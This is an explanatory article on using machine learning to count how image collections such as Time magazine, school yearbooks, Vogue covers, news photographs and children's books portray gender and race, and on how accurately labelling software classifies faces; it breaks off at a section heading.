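# Using machine learning to reveal stereotypes and hidden inequalities in image collections

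## What it means to look for stereotypes in pictures by machine

Researchers in the social sciences, humanities and computer science use machine learning to measure how large collections of pictures portray social groups. These collections include newspaper archives, films, search-engine results and the datasets used to train AI systems. Software finds the people in each picture, sorts them into categories such as woman or man, and records the objects and places around them. Researchers then count the results, usually to look for inequalities in who appears at all and for stereotypes, which are widely shared generalisations about a social group that may or may not match the facts.

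A stereotype can go unnoticed in a large image collection for years because no single picture is wrong. A photograph of a woman cooking dinner is accurate, and an editor has no reason to hesitate before using it. The pattern appears only when someone counts across ten thousand such pictures and finds that the cooks are nearly always women and the people at desks nearly always men, and hardly anyone sees all those pictures together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *REVISE* that the skews in an image dataset often become apparent only after someone has deployed a model trained on it.

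Some patterns are spread across so many pictures that a viewer would hardly think to look for them. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, collected about 300 Google images for each of some 40,000 English words, for a total of 11,346,925, and compared them with human ratings of how abstract each word is. The more abstract the word, the more likely its pictures were to show people, and the more likely those people were to be men, a pattern no one could have seen by looking up a single word.

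### Counting by hand

Social scientists were counting what appeared in pictures long before software could help, using a method called content analysis. *Automatic Image Content Extraction* (Männistö, Seker and colleagues, 2022) dates the method to the years between the world wars, when researchers wanted a way to study the new mass media. A researcher writes a codebook, which lists what to look for and the permitted answers, and coders apply it to each picture. They record manifest content, meaning what any viewer can see, and leave out what a viewer might infer.

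The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Gender Advertisements* (1979), which contains 508 images, supplied many of the categories that later coders used, such as who touches an object lightly and who grips it. Lutz and Collins coded nearly 600 photographs from *National Geographic* on 22 variables each, including smiling, nudity and whether the main figure looked into the camera. For *Fifty Years of Advertising Images* (2010), Mager and Helgeson had two graduate students, a woman and a man, code 7,912 people in 3,212 advertisements from seven American magazines published between 1950 and 2000. They required an agreement score of at least 0.70 between the two coders and dropped the category "old" because it fell short.

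This work is slow because a person has to examine each photograph. For that reason, such studies usually cover 400 to 1,000 photographs, according to Männistö and colleagues.

### From pictures to a table of labels

Software has to label what pictures contain, such as cooks or desks, before anyone can count it. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and counting pixels doesn't show what the picture contains. Text doesn't need this step because it is already divided into words that a program can count.

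The first step in looking for stereotypes in pictures by machine is to find the people, usually by drawing a box around each face or body. Anyone missed at this step is left out of every later count. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) shows how even human annotators can leave people out, using the example of Open Images, a Google dataset of about nine million pictures. A program proposed labels for each picture as a whole, people confirmed or rejected them, and annotators then drew boxes only for the most specific labels. If the confirmed labels were "person" and "woman", the annotators boxed the women but not the men standing beside them. In one wedding photograph the bride has a box but the groom does not, and in a military scene the woman in uniform was left out. Schumann and colleagues instead had annotators box every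 person first and then label them.

The next labels are perceived gender and often age or race. "Perceived" means that an observer or a program assigned the category from appearance, and the person might give a different answer. Many ready-made tools also offer only male and female. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* that this is limiting for a concept as fluid as gender.

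Other programs list the objects in the picture and name the setting. In 2022, Männistö and colleagues graded the difficulty of such tasks using their own judgement rather than tests. They thought it easy to find cats, cars and books or to tell indoors from outdoors, and harder to recognise a hospital, a school or somebody's occupation. They placed recognising social roles, such as mother or neighbour, among the tasks that software might never fully solve.

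The result is a table with one row for each face, and the rest of the work is arithmetic. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), a small example of the whole procedure, audits Google's image results for Holocaust victims. An audit is a systematic check of a system for unequal treatment or portrayal. Amazon's Rekognition software labelled the gender and estimated the age of each person shown. The researchers then computed the average share of women in the results for each country and compared it with the country's score on a gender equality index.

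One kind of program that can do the labelling is a classifier, which learns from examples that people have already labelled. It adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match their labels. It can then sort new pictures, but only into the same categories.

Many models turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that pictures with similar content lie close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with text from the web and places both in the same space. A researcher looking for kitchens can type "a photo of a kitchen" and find the pictures nearest to those words, without first labelling any kitchens by hand.

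CLIP is an early vision-language model, a type of model that learns from pictures and text together. Later ones also answer written questions, so a researcher can paste in part of a codebook and ask which category fits. Guilbeault and Desikan used one such model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, to list the objects in each picture, count the faces and label each face male or female. The newer type seems to label more accurately. *From Codebooks to VLMs* (Prasse, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared both types on climate-change pictures from the platform X. Averaged over the categories, the best question-answering model's accuracy was 0.76 for animals and 0.61 for settings, compared with 0.60 and 0.46 for the best CLIP-type models.

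### Share, association and representation gap

Most of the arithmetic uses three measures, which an invented archive can illustrate. Suppose software finds 1,000 faces in the archive and labels 300 of them as women. Of the 1,000 faces, 100 appear in home scenes.

| | Women | Men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home scenes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All other scenes | 240 | 660 | 900 |
| Whole archive | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

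The women's *share* is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

*Association* is how much more often a group appears with an object, role or setting than its overall share of the collection predicts. If home scenes matched the archive as a whole, about 30 of their 100 faces would be women. The table has 60, so women appear in home scenes at twice their overall rate. Men make up 40% of the faces in home scenes and 70% overall, so they appear there at a little under six tenths of their overall rate.

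Researchers who work on text often use a logarithmic version of the same ratio, pointwise mutual information. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) defines it for a gender *g* and a word *w* as

PMI(*g*, *w*) = log [ *p*(*g*, *w*) / ( *p*(*g*) × *p*(*w*) ) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the two occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. With "home scene" in place of the word, the ratio for the archive is 0.06 / (0.3 × 0.1), which is again 2. The logarithm of the ratio is zero when there is no association, positive when the two occur together more often than expected, and negative when they do so less often.

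The *representation gap* is the difference between a group's share of the people shown and its share in a stated baseline from outside the table, such as a census figure, an equal split or another collection. If women are 30% of the people shown and 40% of the workforce the archive is meant to show, the gap is minus 10 percentage points. Against an equal split it would be minus 20, so a gap means very little without its baseline.

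Measuring share and measuring association can lead to very different conclusions. In the magazines Mager and Helgeson studied, women made up 50.3% of the people, so a study that measured only share would have reported near parity. But women also made up 88.4% of the people in sexually suggestive poses, about 1.8 times their overall share.

### Where a gap can come from

A measured gap can come from the world, the selection of pictures or the labelling software, and the final number looks the same in each case.

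Patterns in photographs can reflect the world as well as editors' choices, because cameras record what is in front of them. *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos (2016)*, an early automated study of millions of pictures, cites hand-coded research in which women in news photographs looked happy more often than men did. It also cites a review of 162 research reports that found that women in general smile more than men. On its own, then, a smile gap in a newspaper's photographs is weak evidence that its editors prefer smiling women.

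Selection covers what determines which moments become pictures and which pictures enter the collection. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) distinguishes selection bias, where a collection favours certain kinds of image, from capture bias, which comes from the photographer's equipment and habits, such as viewpoint and lighting. Researchers also make selections. Mager and Helgeson wanted a balance of men's and women's magazines, but *Cosmopolitan* and *Ladies' Home Journal* supplied 44.6% of their advertisements, against 30.9% from *Esquire* and *Popular Mechanics*. That mix probably partly explains their near-even split between women and men.

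The software may miss people or put them in the wrong category, and it may do so more often for one group than for another.

The invented archive shows how the three add up. Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in question, and the archive contains 330 women, 30 of whom the software has mislabelled as men. The measured share of women is then 20 points below an equal split. Ten of those points come from the workforce itself, seven from the choice of pictures and three from mislabelling. Measured against the workforce baseline, the gap is minus 10 points and comes only from the last two. To measure each part separately, a researcher needs a reliable employment figure and a sample of faces that people have checked by eye. Counting pictures cannot explain why women hold 40% of the jobs.

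### What scale adds and loses

Large collections help most when some categories contain few pictures. Only 100 of the invented archive's 1,000 faces are in home scenes, and if a researcher divides those by gender, age and decade, some groups will shrink to two or three people. The hand-coded studies of climate-change imagery that Prasse and colleagues review used between 350 and 1,869 pictures, while their own collection has more than 1.2 million. Researchers can also add variables with little extra work. Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020), in *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, ran face and gender detection on films from more than three decades, and could compare women's presence on screen with genre, budget and box-office takings.

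A less obvious benefit of software is that it can label the ordinary pictures as well as the interesting ones. Männistö and colleagues cite Wilmott, who in 2017 coded 299 photographs of Syrian refugees from three British news websites and found no major differences between the outlets. Because nobody had coded the other photographs on those sites, it was impossible to tell whether refugees looked into the camera less often than everyone else did, which is arguably the more important comparison.

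When software replaces human coders, the main loss is in meaning. Grady, who coded 590 advertisements from *Life* magazine by hand, noticed that in the era of segregation Black figures tended to look at white figures admiringly, while the white figures looked back with condescension. Software can estimate the direction of a gaze, but Männistö and colleagues thought that telling an admiring look from a patronising one would be very challenging for it. They also worried that researchers would quietly drop any category their tools did not offer. A current vision-language model will answer a question about condescension, but the researcher still has to find out whether human coders would agree.

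Exact totals are also unreliable. Männistö and colleagues advise against claims such as "this collection contains exactly 4,521 persons". They are more comfortable saying that one collection has 30% more people per photograph than another, provided that the software errs at about the same rate on both. Errors on single pictures may cancel out in the totals. In Prasse and colleagues' larger collection, they very nearly did for animals but not for settings, so counts of home scenes may be unreliable.

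Hand coding therefore remains part of the automated procedure. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) treats automated content analysis as a measurement problem, in which the instrument has to agree with a trusted reference, and warns that even accurate labels can bias the statistics researchers later compute from them. One remedy is to have people code a subsample and use it to correct the estimates. People also have to judge which patterns are a problem. The tool that Wang and colleagues built can flag many skews in a dataset, but it leaves that judgment to the user, who is expected to know the cultural and historical background.

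## Counts of who appears in photograph archives and print media, and how

Magazines, newspapers and yearbooks carry dates, so researchers can count the faces in them, follow patterns over decades and compare these with the history of the period. In *What's in a Face?*, Jofre, Cole and colleagues (2020) counted 327,322 faces in 3,389 issues of the American news magazine *Time* from 1923 to 2014, then read some of the articles to work out why the share of women had risen and fallen.

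### Women's faces in *Time*

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, drew boxes around the first faces and labelled them by hand. This sample contained 8,789 faces from 100 issues of Time, according to *Faces extracted from Time Magazine 1923-2014* (Jofre, Berardi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used it to train a program to find faces and a classifier to label each one female or male. Women's share rose and fell in much the same way in the hand-labelled sample as in the automated count, so the software is unlikely to have produced this pattern by itself.

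The share climbed from the 1920s to a peak in the mid-to-late 1940s and dropped from the mid-1950s to the early 1960s. It peaked again in the 1970s, dropped in the 1980s and rose steadily from the early 1990s. A regular reader of *Time* would probably have missed these changes, because the share varied so much from one issue to the next that the trend became clear only after the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the figures.

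Jofre and colleagues read issues from 1940 to 1990 in which more than 40% of the faces were women's, issues and articles that historians had already discussed, and articles that a database search returned for "woman", "women" or "housewife". They connect the 1940s peak with women's wartime work in jobs that men had usually held, and the fall after it with the pressure on women to be good wives and mothers. In those years *Time* called notable women housewives whether or not they were. The 1970s peak coincided with the women's liberation movement, which also pushed the magazine to become a fairer workplace. For the 1980s, they rely on Susan Faludi's book *Backlash*, which describes the decade as one that rejected feminism.

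The "housewife" label is useful evidence because it comes from the words rather than the face count. The other links to historical events are weaker because almost any rise or fall between 1940 and 1990 can be matched to some event in American history. The reading list also included issues with unusually many women but had no similar rule for issues with unusually few.

The count also mixes articles with advertisements. At an earlier stage of the project, Brennan, Berardi and colleagues, in *Women’s Faces and Women’s Rights*, noticed that as the number of women in the magazine rose, the proportion of women in advertisements seemed to fall. A change in the amount of advertising can alter women's overall share of faces even if their share within advertisements and within articles stays the same. Suppose women were 40% of the faces in advertisements and 15% of those in articles. If advertisements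 supplied half of all the faces, women's overall share would be 27.5%. If they supplied a third, it would be about 23%. Separate curves for advertisements and articles would show how much of the trend came from articles.

### Smiles in school yearbooks

The editors of *Time* chose whom to print, whereas a yearbook shows a whole graduating class in a standard format. For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 949 scanned yearbooks from American high schools, dating from 1905 to 2013. They kept the 37,921 portraits in which the student faced the camera.

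The smile measure used software that marks points on a face, and averaged two angles at the mouth to calculate how far the lips curved. It was tested on a separate set of pictures of three women and three men, already graded from 0 to 5 for how hard the muscle at the corner of the lips was pulling. The average lip curve rose with the grade.

Smiles grew quickly from the 1900s to the 1950s and have continued to grow, except for a dip between the 1950s and the 1960s that Ginosar and colleagues found no mention of in earlier research. Women smiled more than men throughout. The overall rise fits the work of Kotchemidova, who had examined photographs by hand and suggested that Kodak's advertising taught Americans to smile for the camera. A single portrait could not show these trends, because a serious expression might reflect the student's personality rather than the period.

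Part of the rise may come from a change in who was photographed. In the early 1900s fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school, and by the end of the 1960s almost 50% did. Most Black Americans, especially in the South, remained outside the standard high school system until mid-century. The portraits of 1910 and 1970 therefore show different parts of the population, and the yearbooks contain no information that would distinguish a change in manners from a change in who attended school.

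That problem affects the gap between women and men much less, because they were in the same schools in the same years. This makes the yearbook gap better evidence of a social norm than the smile gap that *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* measured in the press, where an editor picks the moment. But photographers may have asked girls to smile more often than they asked boys to, and a requested smile would look the same in a portrait as a spontaneous one.

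Yearbooks also suggest that women's appearance changed faster than men's. When Ginosar and colleagues averaged the portraits from each decade, the men wore suits in every decade, while women's hair went from finger waves in the 1930s to perms in the 1980s. *IMAGO* (Stacchio, Angeli and colleagues, 2020) cites a model trained to predict the year of a yearbook portrait. Its predictions were within five years for 65.3% of the women and 46.4% of the men, probably because men's clothes and hair offered fewer clues to the year.

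Stacchio and colleagues worked with about 80,000 photographs from the albums of around 1,500 Italian families, and sorted a labelled subset by date and by setting, such as work, school or free time. They did not count who appears in each setting. Such a count would be useful to compare with the press, because the families took or kept these pictures for themselves.

### Size and position on the page

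Goffman thought that advertisers signal a person's importance by the size of the figure, and that viewers overlook such signals because they seem natural. Critics objected that he had picked advertisements to suit his argument. Wevers and Smits note in *Advertising Gender* that he chose his categories partly because he could find almost no counterexamples, such as a picture of a larger woman in charge.

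They proposed to test Goffman's account on thousands of Dutch newspaper advertisements from 1920 to 1990, including those that might contradict it. Software would find each face, label it female or male, and record its size and position. In a Coca-Cola advertisement from 1959, for example, a man sits at the centre with two women and another man around him. A single advertisement like this is not evidence for the account, because somebody has to be in the middle. If Goffman is right, though, across thousands of advertisements the person in the middle will usually be a man.

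The proposal contains no totals, so it neither confirms nor refutes him. *Detecting Faces, Visual Medium Types, and Gender in Historical Advertisements, 1950–1995* (2020) reports that software labelled gender accurately in historical advertisements overall but struggled with relatively small or large faces. This is a problem for any test of his claim, because the labelling errors may depend on size, which is what the researcher wants to measure. If the software mistook small men for women more often than small women for men, women would come out smaller on average even if advertisers had treated both alike.

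Objects and settings in old pictures are also hard for models to label. Wevers, Vriend and de Bruin (2022) call existing models' labels ahistorical and often irrelevant to their collection of Dutch press photographs. *Vintage Vision*, by Sørensen, Meyer and Thomasen, shows a soldier's sabre that a model labelled as a skateboard.

A research summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that magazines commonly place pictures of men above pictures of women. In the experiments it describes, people who saw pages with the men higher agreed more with gender stereotypes than people who saw pages with the women higher. The effect was modest, but hardly any magazine readers would think to look for it.

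### *Vogue* covers and film casts

Size on the page can also differ by race. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, studied more than 300,000 images from five decades of fashion magazines and films. They used a classifier to sort faces by perceived race and merged its East Asian and Southeast Asian categories.

Researchers bought all 648 issues of American *Vogue* from 1970 to 2023. White models appeared on more than 70% of the covers in every year from 1970 to 2016 except 1989. The covers then changed quickly, and from 2019 to 2023 more than a quarter of them showed Black models. About 84% of the 41,222 models the researchers counted inside the magazine were white. The average white model took up 0.26 million pixels of the scanned page, compared with 0.18 million for Asian models and 0.19 million for Middle Eastern and Indian models.

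Picture sizes varied widely around those averages. The standard deviation for white models was 0.59 million pixels, more than twice the average, so a reader would find some white models in tiny pictures and some Asian models in large ones. The difference in average size might also come from the kind of page. If Asian models appeared less often in full-page advertisements and more often in small news pictures, they would take up less space on average even if both groups got equal space within each kind of page. Comparing models within the same kind of page would show whether this explains the difference.

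More surprisingly, white models appeared on 86% of *Vogue Japan*'s covers, 70% of *Vogue Thailand*'s and 65% of *Vogue Korea*'s. A Japanese reader may well have noticed this without software, but the count shows that the same thing happened in most of the 21 editions. Editions of one magazine may share photographs and agencies, however, so their choices may not be independent.

AlDahoul and colleagues used cast lists from 12,907 American films and took most actors' gender from the pronouns in their online biographies, which avoids much of the guesswork in labelling faces. Women's share of roles peaked at 40.4% in 2019. White actors held 85.4% of roles in 1996 and 56.2% in 2023.

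Across the films, male actors were on average 3.9 years older than female actors between 1960 and 1970, and the gap grew to 7 years between 2000 and 2010. Women's careers were also shorter, at 13.7 years compared with 18.7 for men. Cast lists don't record why a career ended, so they can't show whether studios stopped hiring an actress or she left for other reasons. The researchers also had to leave out actors without a photograph or date of birth online, who were probably less famous.

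### Pose on film posters

AlDahoul and colleagues analysed about 100,000 posters for films released between 1950 and 2023, drawn from the 200 most popular films a year in each of 11 languages. Women were more likely to appear with their whole body visible, and men with only the face or upper body. This held in most genres of English-language films, with drama as the exception. Women reclined more often than men in all 11 languages and sat more often in eight of them.

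The researchers also wanted to measure the impression a pose gives, which is much harder. They used GPT-4 with Vision, an early vision-language model, to describe in at most seven words how each poster portrayed its women and, separately, its men. A program grouped similar descriptions into 20 clusters. The researchers chose three, sensual, submissive and dominant, and listed 20 words for each. A poster counted as sensual if the description contained a word such as "seductive" or "alluring". "Commanding" counted as dominant, and "supine", which simply means lying face up, counted as submissive.

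By this measure, women made up 99.7% of the sensual portrayals and 62.4% of the submissive ones, and men made up 93.2% of the dominant ones. A figure as lopsided as 99.7% may reflect the choice of words as well as the content of the posters. English writers use "alluring" and "voluptuous" mostly for women, and GPT-4 learned its vocabulary from such writing. GPT-4 could also distinguish which question was about women when it generated its words, so it might have described the same pose as "alluring" in a woman and "confident" in a man.

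Three people checked GPT-4's labels and agreed with them at least 81% of the time but, like GPT-4, they could see which figures were women. A better check would reduce each figure to an outline that hides its gender and ask for the description again. The results for standing, sitting and reclining are more reliable, because those words mean the same for everyone.

*Depiction of Gender and Gender Roles in Posters* (Piibeleht, 2025) found a similar division in posters from the digital archive of Estonia's national library. Men had active, serious and formal roles, while women were passive and decorative. The models recognised some features with moderate accuracy but were imprecise on more complex ones. "Decorative" is a highly complex label, so this study supports the pattern only weakly.

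### An experiment with inclusive covers and posters

Counting pictures doesn't show whether they affect anyone, so AlDahoul and colleagues ran three survey experiments, each with 600 people in the United States. They divided each sample into three groups of 200. One group saw eight stereotypical images, another saw eight images chosen to contradict the stereotype, and the third saw no images.

In the first experiment, participants saw *Vogue* covers with only white models, covers with a racially mixed set of models, or no covers. They then rated how strongly they associated four words, including "beautiful" and "classy", with each racial group. Those who saw the mixed set gave Asian and Latino people higher ratings than those who saw no covers did. The increase for Black people was small enough to be due to chance.

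AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that inclusive content reduces bias, but the mixed covers also raised the ratings of white people from 55.74 to 63.87. The gap between white people and each other group therefore changed as follows.

| Group rated | Change in rating after mixed covers, compared with no covers | Change in the gap with white people |
|---|---|---|
| White | +8.13 | |
| Asian | +8.86 | 0.73 narrower |
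| Latino | +5.14 | 2.99 wider |
| Black | +2.61 | 5.52 wider |

Mixed covers look better when compared with all-white covers, which raised the ratings of white people by about the same amount but had no measurable effect on the ratings of anyone else. So the experiment supports replacing all-white covers with mixed ones, but it doesn't show that seeing mixed covers leaves people less biased than seeing no covers.

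In the second experiment, people saw film posters and estimated how often members of each group hold leadership positions. Posters with mixed casts raised the estimates for Black and Latino people by about four points each and made no clear difference for Asian people. After posters with all-white casts, the estimates for all three groups fell, by 9.53 points for Asian people and by less for the other two. This is clearer evidence that pictures can shift beliefs, at least for a few minutes. The researchers did not compare the estimates with real figures, so it is unclear whether the new estimates were more accurate.

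In the third, people who had seen posters of actresses in revealing clothes agreed slightly more (0.34 points on a seven-point scale) that "women in media are cast for their looks". Their agreement may not reflect a stereotype about women, because someone who has just looked at eight such posters could reasonably say that the film industry chooses women for their looks, and disapprove of it.

### News photographs and the articles beside them

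News pictures come with text, so researchers can study which faces editors choose for which stories. *Visual Representation and Stereotypes in News Media* (Ash, Durante and colleagues, 2022) uses articles that the *New York Times* and Fox News published online between 2000 and 2020, about 690,000 of which had a picture. A classifier labelled the gender and ethnicity of each face, and the researchers compared each group's share of the faces with its share of the US population.

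Women are slightly more than half of the population but made up less than a third of the faces in the two outlets that Ash and colleagues studied. Pew Research Center's *Men Appear Twice as Often as Women in News Photos on Facebook* reports a similar ratio for 17 American news organisations in the spring of 2018, so the result isn't specific to those two outlets. In those two outlets, white people appeared more often than their population share and Hispanic people less often. The classifier identified ethnicity correctly only 73% of the time, and it may have undercounted Hispanic people by labelling some of them white.

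Overall, Black people's share of the faces was close to their share of the population. But when Ash and colleagues divided the pictures by news section, they found that Black people were heavily over-represented in sport and under-represented in almost every other section, including politics, science and technology. Women were under-represented in every section except lifestyle.

The population is a questionable baseline for a politics page, since a newspaper that covers a mostly male parliament will show mostly men. Ash and colleagues acknowledge this, and two of their comparisons avoid part of the problem.

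The first compares articles within the same outlet, section and month. Articles about crime had a larger share of Black faces than other articles, and articles about immigration had a larger share of Hispanic faces. Both links were stronger at Fox News. The extra share for crime was no more than about two percentage points, too little for a reader to notice from day to day. Part of this extra share may reflect who was involved in the events. The difference between the outlets is harder to explain that way, because both were covering the same country. It suggests that editors' choices of stories or pictures played a part.

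For the second comparison, Ash and colleagues searched the text for nearly 9,000 job titles and checked which faces appeared beside each. White faces tended to appear with jobs such as attorney general, and Black faces with lower-skilled service jobs in health and education. The pattern remained after they allowed for how many people from each group do each job, which makes it some of the best evidence in these archives of a stereotype that goes beyond real differences in employment. One weakness is that the person pictured may not hold the job mentioned, as when an article that mentions an attorney general carries a photograph of the defendant.

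They also found that the gender and ethnicity of an article's author were related to those of the people in its pictures, even within the same section and period. When a group's share of a section's editors rose, so did its share of the faces. Editors may prefer pictures of people like themselves, but the same numbers would result if, for example, a newspaper hired more Hispanic editors and decided to cover Hispanic communities at the same time.

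The sections a study covers can change its results. Ibrahim, Zaffar and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, studied 123,337 pictures from the *New York Times* and Fox News between 2012 and 2022, but only from pages on food, travel, sport and the arts. They found that the *New York Times* generally showed racial minorities more often than Fox News did, except for Black people in sport. Ash and colleagues, who included politics and world news from the same outlets, found that Fox News showed more Hispanic people. The results are compatible if many of Fox News's pictures of Hispanic people accompanied stories about immigration, which Ibrahim and colleagues left out of their image count.

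### Pictures of artificial intelligence

In *The gendered lens of AI*, Chen, Zhai and Sun (2024) collected pictures from articles about AI published between 2010 and 2022 and kept the 28,199 that contained exactly one face. After they removed robots and cartoon figures, 21,595 human faces remained, and 83.5% of them were men. The share was about the same on news sites, technology sites and social media. Their software misclassified men as women more often than the reverse, so the true share may be a little higher.

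Many of the pictures show well-known people, and the count includes the same man again each time his picture appears. When Chen and colleagues grouped the pictures by visual similarity, women made up 7% to 14% of the close-ups of famous figures, depending on the type of website, and 25% to 32% of the people giving talks. The imbalance may therefore be worst where editors choose a familiar face, but fame in the field is itself unequal between men and women. Without figures on the gender balance among people who work in AI or lead its companies, the 83.5% is not enough to judge how far the pictures depart from reality.

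Chen and colleagues also conclude that the pictures make women look less powerful than men, but their evidence for this is weak. They first tried to train a program to recognise posture and gestures, but it did little better than chance. They then coded 2,000 pictures by hand and could use only 439 of them. In those, looking away from the camera was very slightly more common among women, but so was standing upright, which they had expected to be more common among men.

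They also used such details to predict whether the person was a woman or a man, and were right 67.7% of the time. If men made up as large a share of the 439 pictures as of the whole collection, always answering "man" would have been more accurate. The count of men and women is convincing, but the result for pose is unproven.

### Skin colour in children's books

Race labels do not capture how skin colour varies within each category. In *What We Teach about Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023) measured the skin colour of characters in award-winning American children's books from the past century. The software they used finds characters in illustrations as well as photographs, then classifies their race, gender and age (Adukia, 2021).

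Darker-skinned characters became more common over time, but the most influential books continued to show a larger proportion of light-skinned characters than the other books did. Adukia and colleagues found that this held even when they took race into account. A set of books can have lighter characters on average because it contains more white characters or because it shows characters of the same race in lighter shades. A difference that remains after accounting for race suggests the second explanation, which a count of Black and white characters would not reveal.

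Children in the books also had lighter skin than adults on average. A parent reading aloud would have no reason to compare children's skin colour with adults', let alone across a century of books. The average doesn't show whether illustrators gave children lighter skin than adults of the same race, or whether authors more often chose white characters for stories about children. Lighting could also contribute to such a difference in photographs, but not in these books, because illustrators choose every colour.

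Adukia and colleagues looked beyond the pictures for reasons the pattern might persist. They found that people tend to buy books about characters who share their own identity, and that the kinds of children's books bought in a neighbourhood are related to its political beliefs. They also found that books centred on less dominant groups cost more, and that libraries serving mostly white communities hold fewer copies of them. Two children of the same age could therefore grow up with books that show very different sets of faces, even if every illustrator had drawn the same mix of characters.

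## How accurately software labels the people in photographs

Most counts of who appears in archives depend on software that finds people and labels their perceived gender or race. Ash and colleagues' classifier identified ethnicity correctly 73% of the time. A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a gap between groups, because it doesn't show which people the software mislabeled or in what kind of picture.

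### Pictures of members of Congress

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested commercial software on official portraits of members of the US Congress that first met in January 2017 and on 198,170 pictures that the members had posted on Twitter. In the portraits, people with the same job pose for the same purpose, wearing business clothes and looking at the camera, so large differences between the women's and men's labels probably come from the software. The tweeted pictures are more like the mixed collections that researchers usually study.

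The main test used Google Cloud Vision, a service that returned about five labels per picture. Crowd workers checked the labels for 9,250 of the tweeted pictures and noted whether they could see women or men. The service detected men more often than women in both sets of pictures.

| Pictures | Women detected | Men detected |
|---|---|---|
| Official portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Tweeted pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |

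The service rarely reported a woman or man whom the workers couldn't see, so its main error was missing people. This alone can create a gender gap in the results. If 1,000 of the tweeted pictures showed women and 1,000 showed men, the service would find women in 258 and men in 453, so women would make up 36% of the detections instead of 50%.

The labels were mostly accurate but not fair. Hundreds of labels could be true of any picture, and the service tended to return different ones for women and men. Portraits of women received about three times as many labels for physical traits as portraits of men (5.3 compared with 1.8) and fewer for occupation (3.0 compared with 4.7). The service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men, although about 90% of the men had a full head of hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more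 often than to men, while men were more likely to receive "military officer" or "white collar worker".

Google's service also labelled more than 90% of the congresswomen as smiling, but fewer than 25% of the congressmen. When the researchers counted smiles themselves, they found them on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. The software had widened a gap of five percentage points to more than 65. The researchers found many expressions hard to judge and advise against using the label at all. The yearbook study measured the curve of the lips instead, so this result doesn't refute it.

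Errors like these could mislead someone studying what politicians post. The service applied the label "girl" to about 5% of the pictures that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. It had also labelled adult congresswomen "girl" in their portraits, so the women may have posted more pictures of themselves rather than more pictures of children.

Schwemmer and colleagues found similar problems when they ran the portraits through Amazon's and Microsoft's services. Amazon's service labelled some of the women "kid" or "teen", although nobody in the set was younger than 34. Microsoft's returned "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits of women that contained neither. Such errors would be especially damaging in a study of how often women appear in home scenes, because the stereotype would come from the software rather than the photographs.

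These results are out of date. Google removed its "man" and "woman" labels in 2020, and companies often change their services without telling users. Researchers need to test the software at the time of their study, on the kind of pictures they are studying.

### What one accuracy figure can hide

*The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images*, a 2019 Pew Research Center essay, describes another early test. Pew had built its own classifier to count women and men in Google search results and in news photographs on Facebook. To learn how the choice of training pictures affected accuracy, its researchers trained more than 2,000 models on faces from seven collections. Every training set was the same size and contained equal numbers of women and men.

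Models trained on a single collection labelled between 74% and 82% of the test faces correctly, compared with 87% for a model trained on a mixture of all seven. The test faces came from the same seven collections, so the mixed model had an advantage that it might not have on other photographs, such as those in newspapers from the 1930s.

Models trained on equal numbers of women and men were not equally accurate on both. Those trained on six of the eight training sets were more accurate on men, and those trained on the other two were substantially more accurate on women. Pew Research Center could not fully explain why. It gives the example of a model that is 76% accurate overall but correctly labels only 60% of women, compared with 93% of men. If half the people in a collection were women, that model would label only 33.5% of the people as women.

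Other early tests also found errors in both directions. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports 92% accuracy for darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% for those with short hair. In *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022), error rates were slightly higher for masculine-looking people on all but one of the datasets. A researcher therefore can't adjust every count of women upwards on the assumption that software undercounts them.

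### How current models perform

Newer models are much better at labelling gender when the face is clear. Luo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Vision to DeepFace, a free face-analysis package, on 87 pictures from YouTube and TikTok that each contained one face. GPT-4 correctly labelled 96% of the women and 97% of the men, while DeepFace correctly labelled 44% and 42%. Random guessing would have scored higher than DeepFace, so part of its poor score may come from a fault in the test. GPT-4 was no better with negative emotions, and did not correctly identify any angry, frightened or sad faces.

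Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine vision-language models on about 2,000 faces, divided equally between women and men and among seven racial groups. When the pictures included some of the surroundings, the best model matched the human labels for gender 97% of the time. The best result for race was 69%. These are small models that researchers can download and run, and the largest commercial models may do better.

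Accuracy on race also varies widely between groups. The model that scored 69% overall was right for 92% of East Asian faces, 54% of Latino faces and 42% of Southeast Asian faces. Several models labelled most Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. AlDahoul and colleagues avoided this confusion by merging the two categories.

Another of the models, LaViDa-Dream, labelled 63% of Latino faces and 34% of white faces as East Asian when given only a tight crop of the face. With its errors for all seven groups combined, it would label about 53% of the people in the test set as East Asian, when the true figure was one in seven. A closely related model tended to label Latino faces as Indian or white instead. Some disagreement is inevitable because people disagree about race labels too, but as Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out, ambiguous faces can't explain why two models make such different mistakes on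 the same pictures. Changing the model could change which group appears to be over-represented.

### When errors shrink a gap

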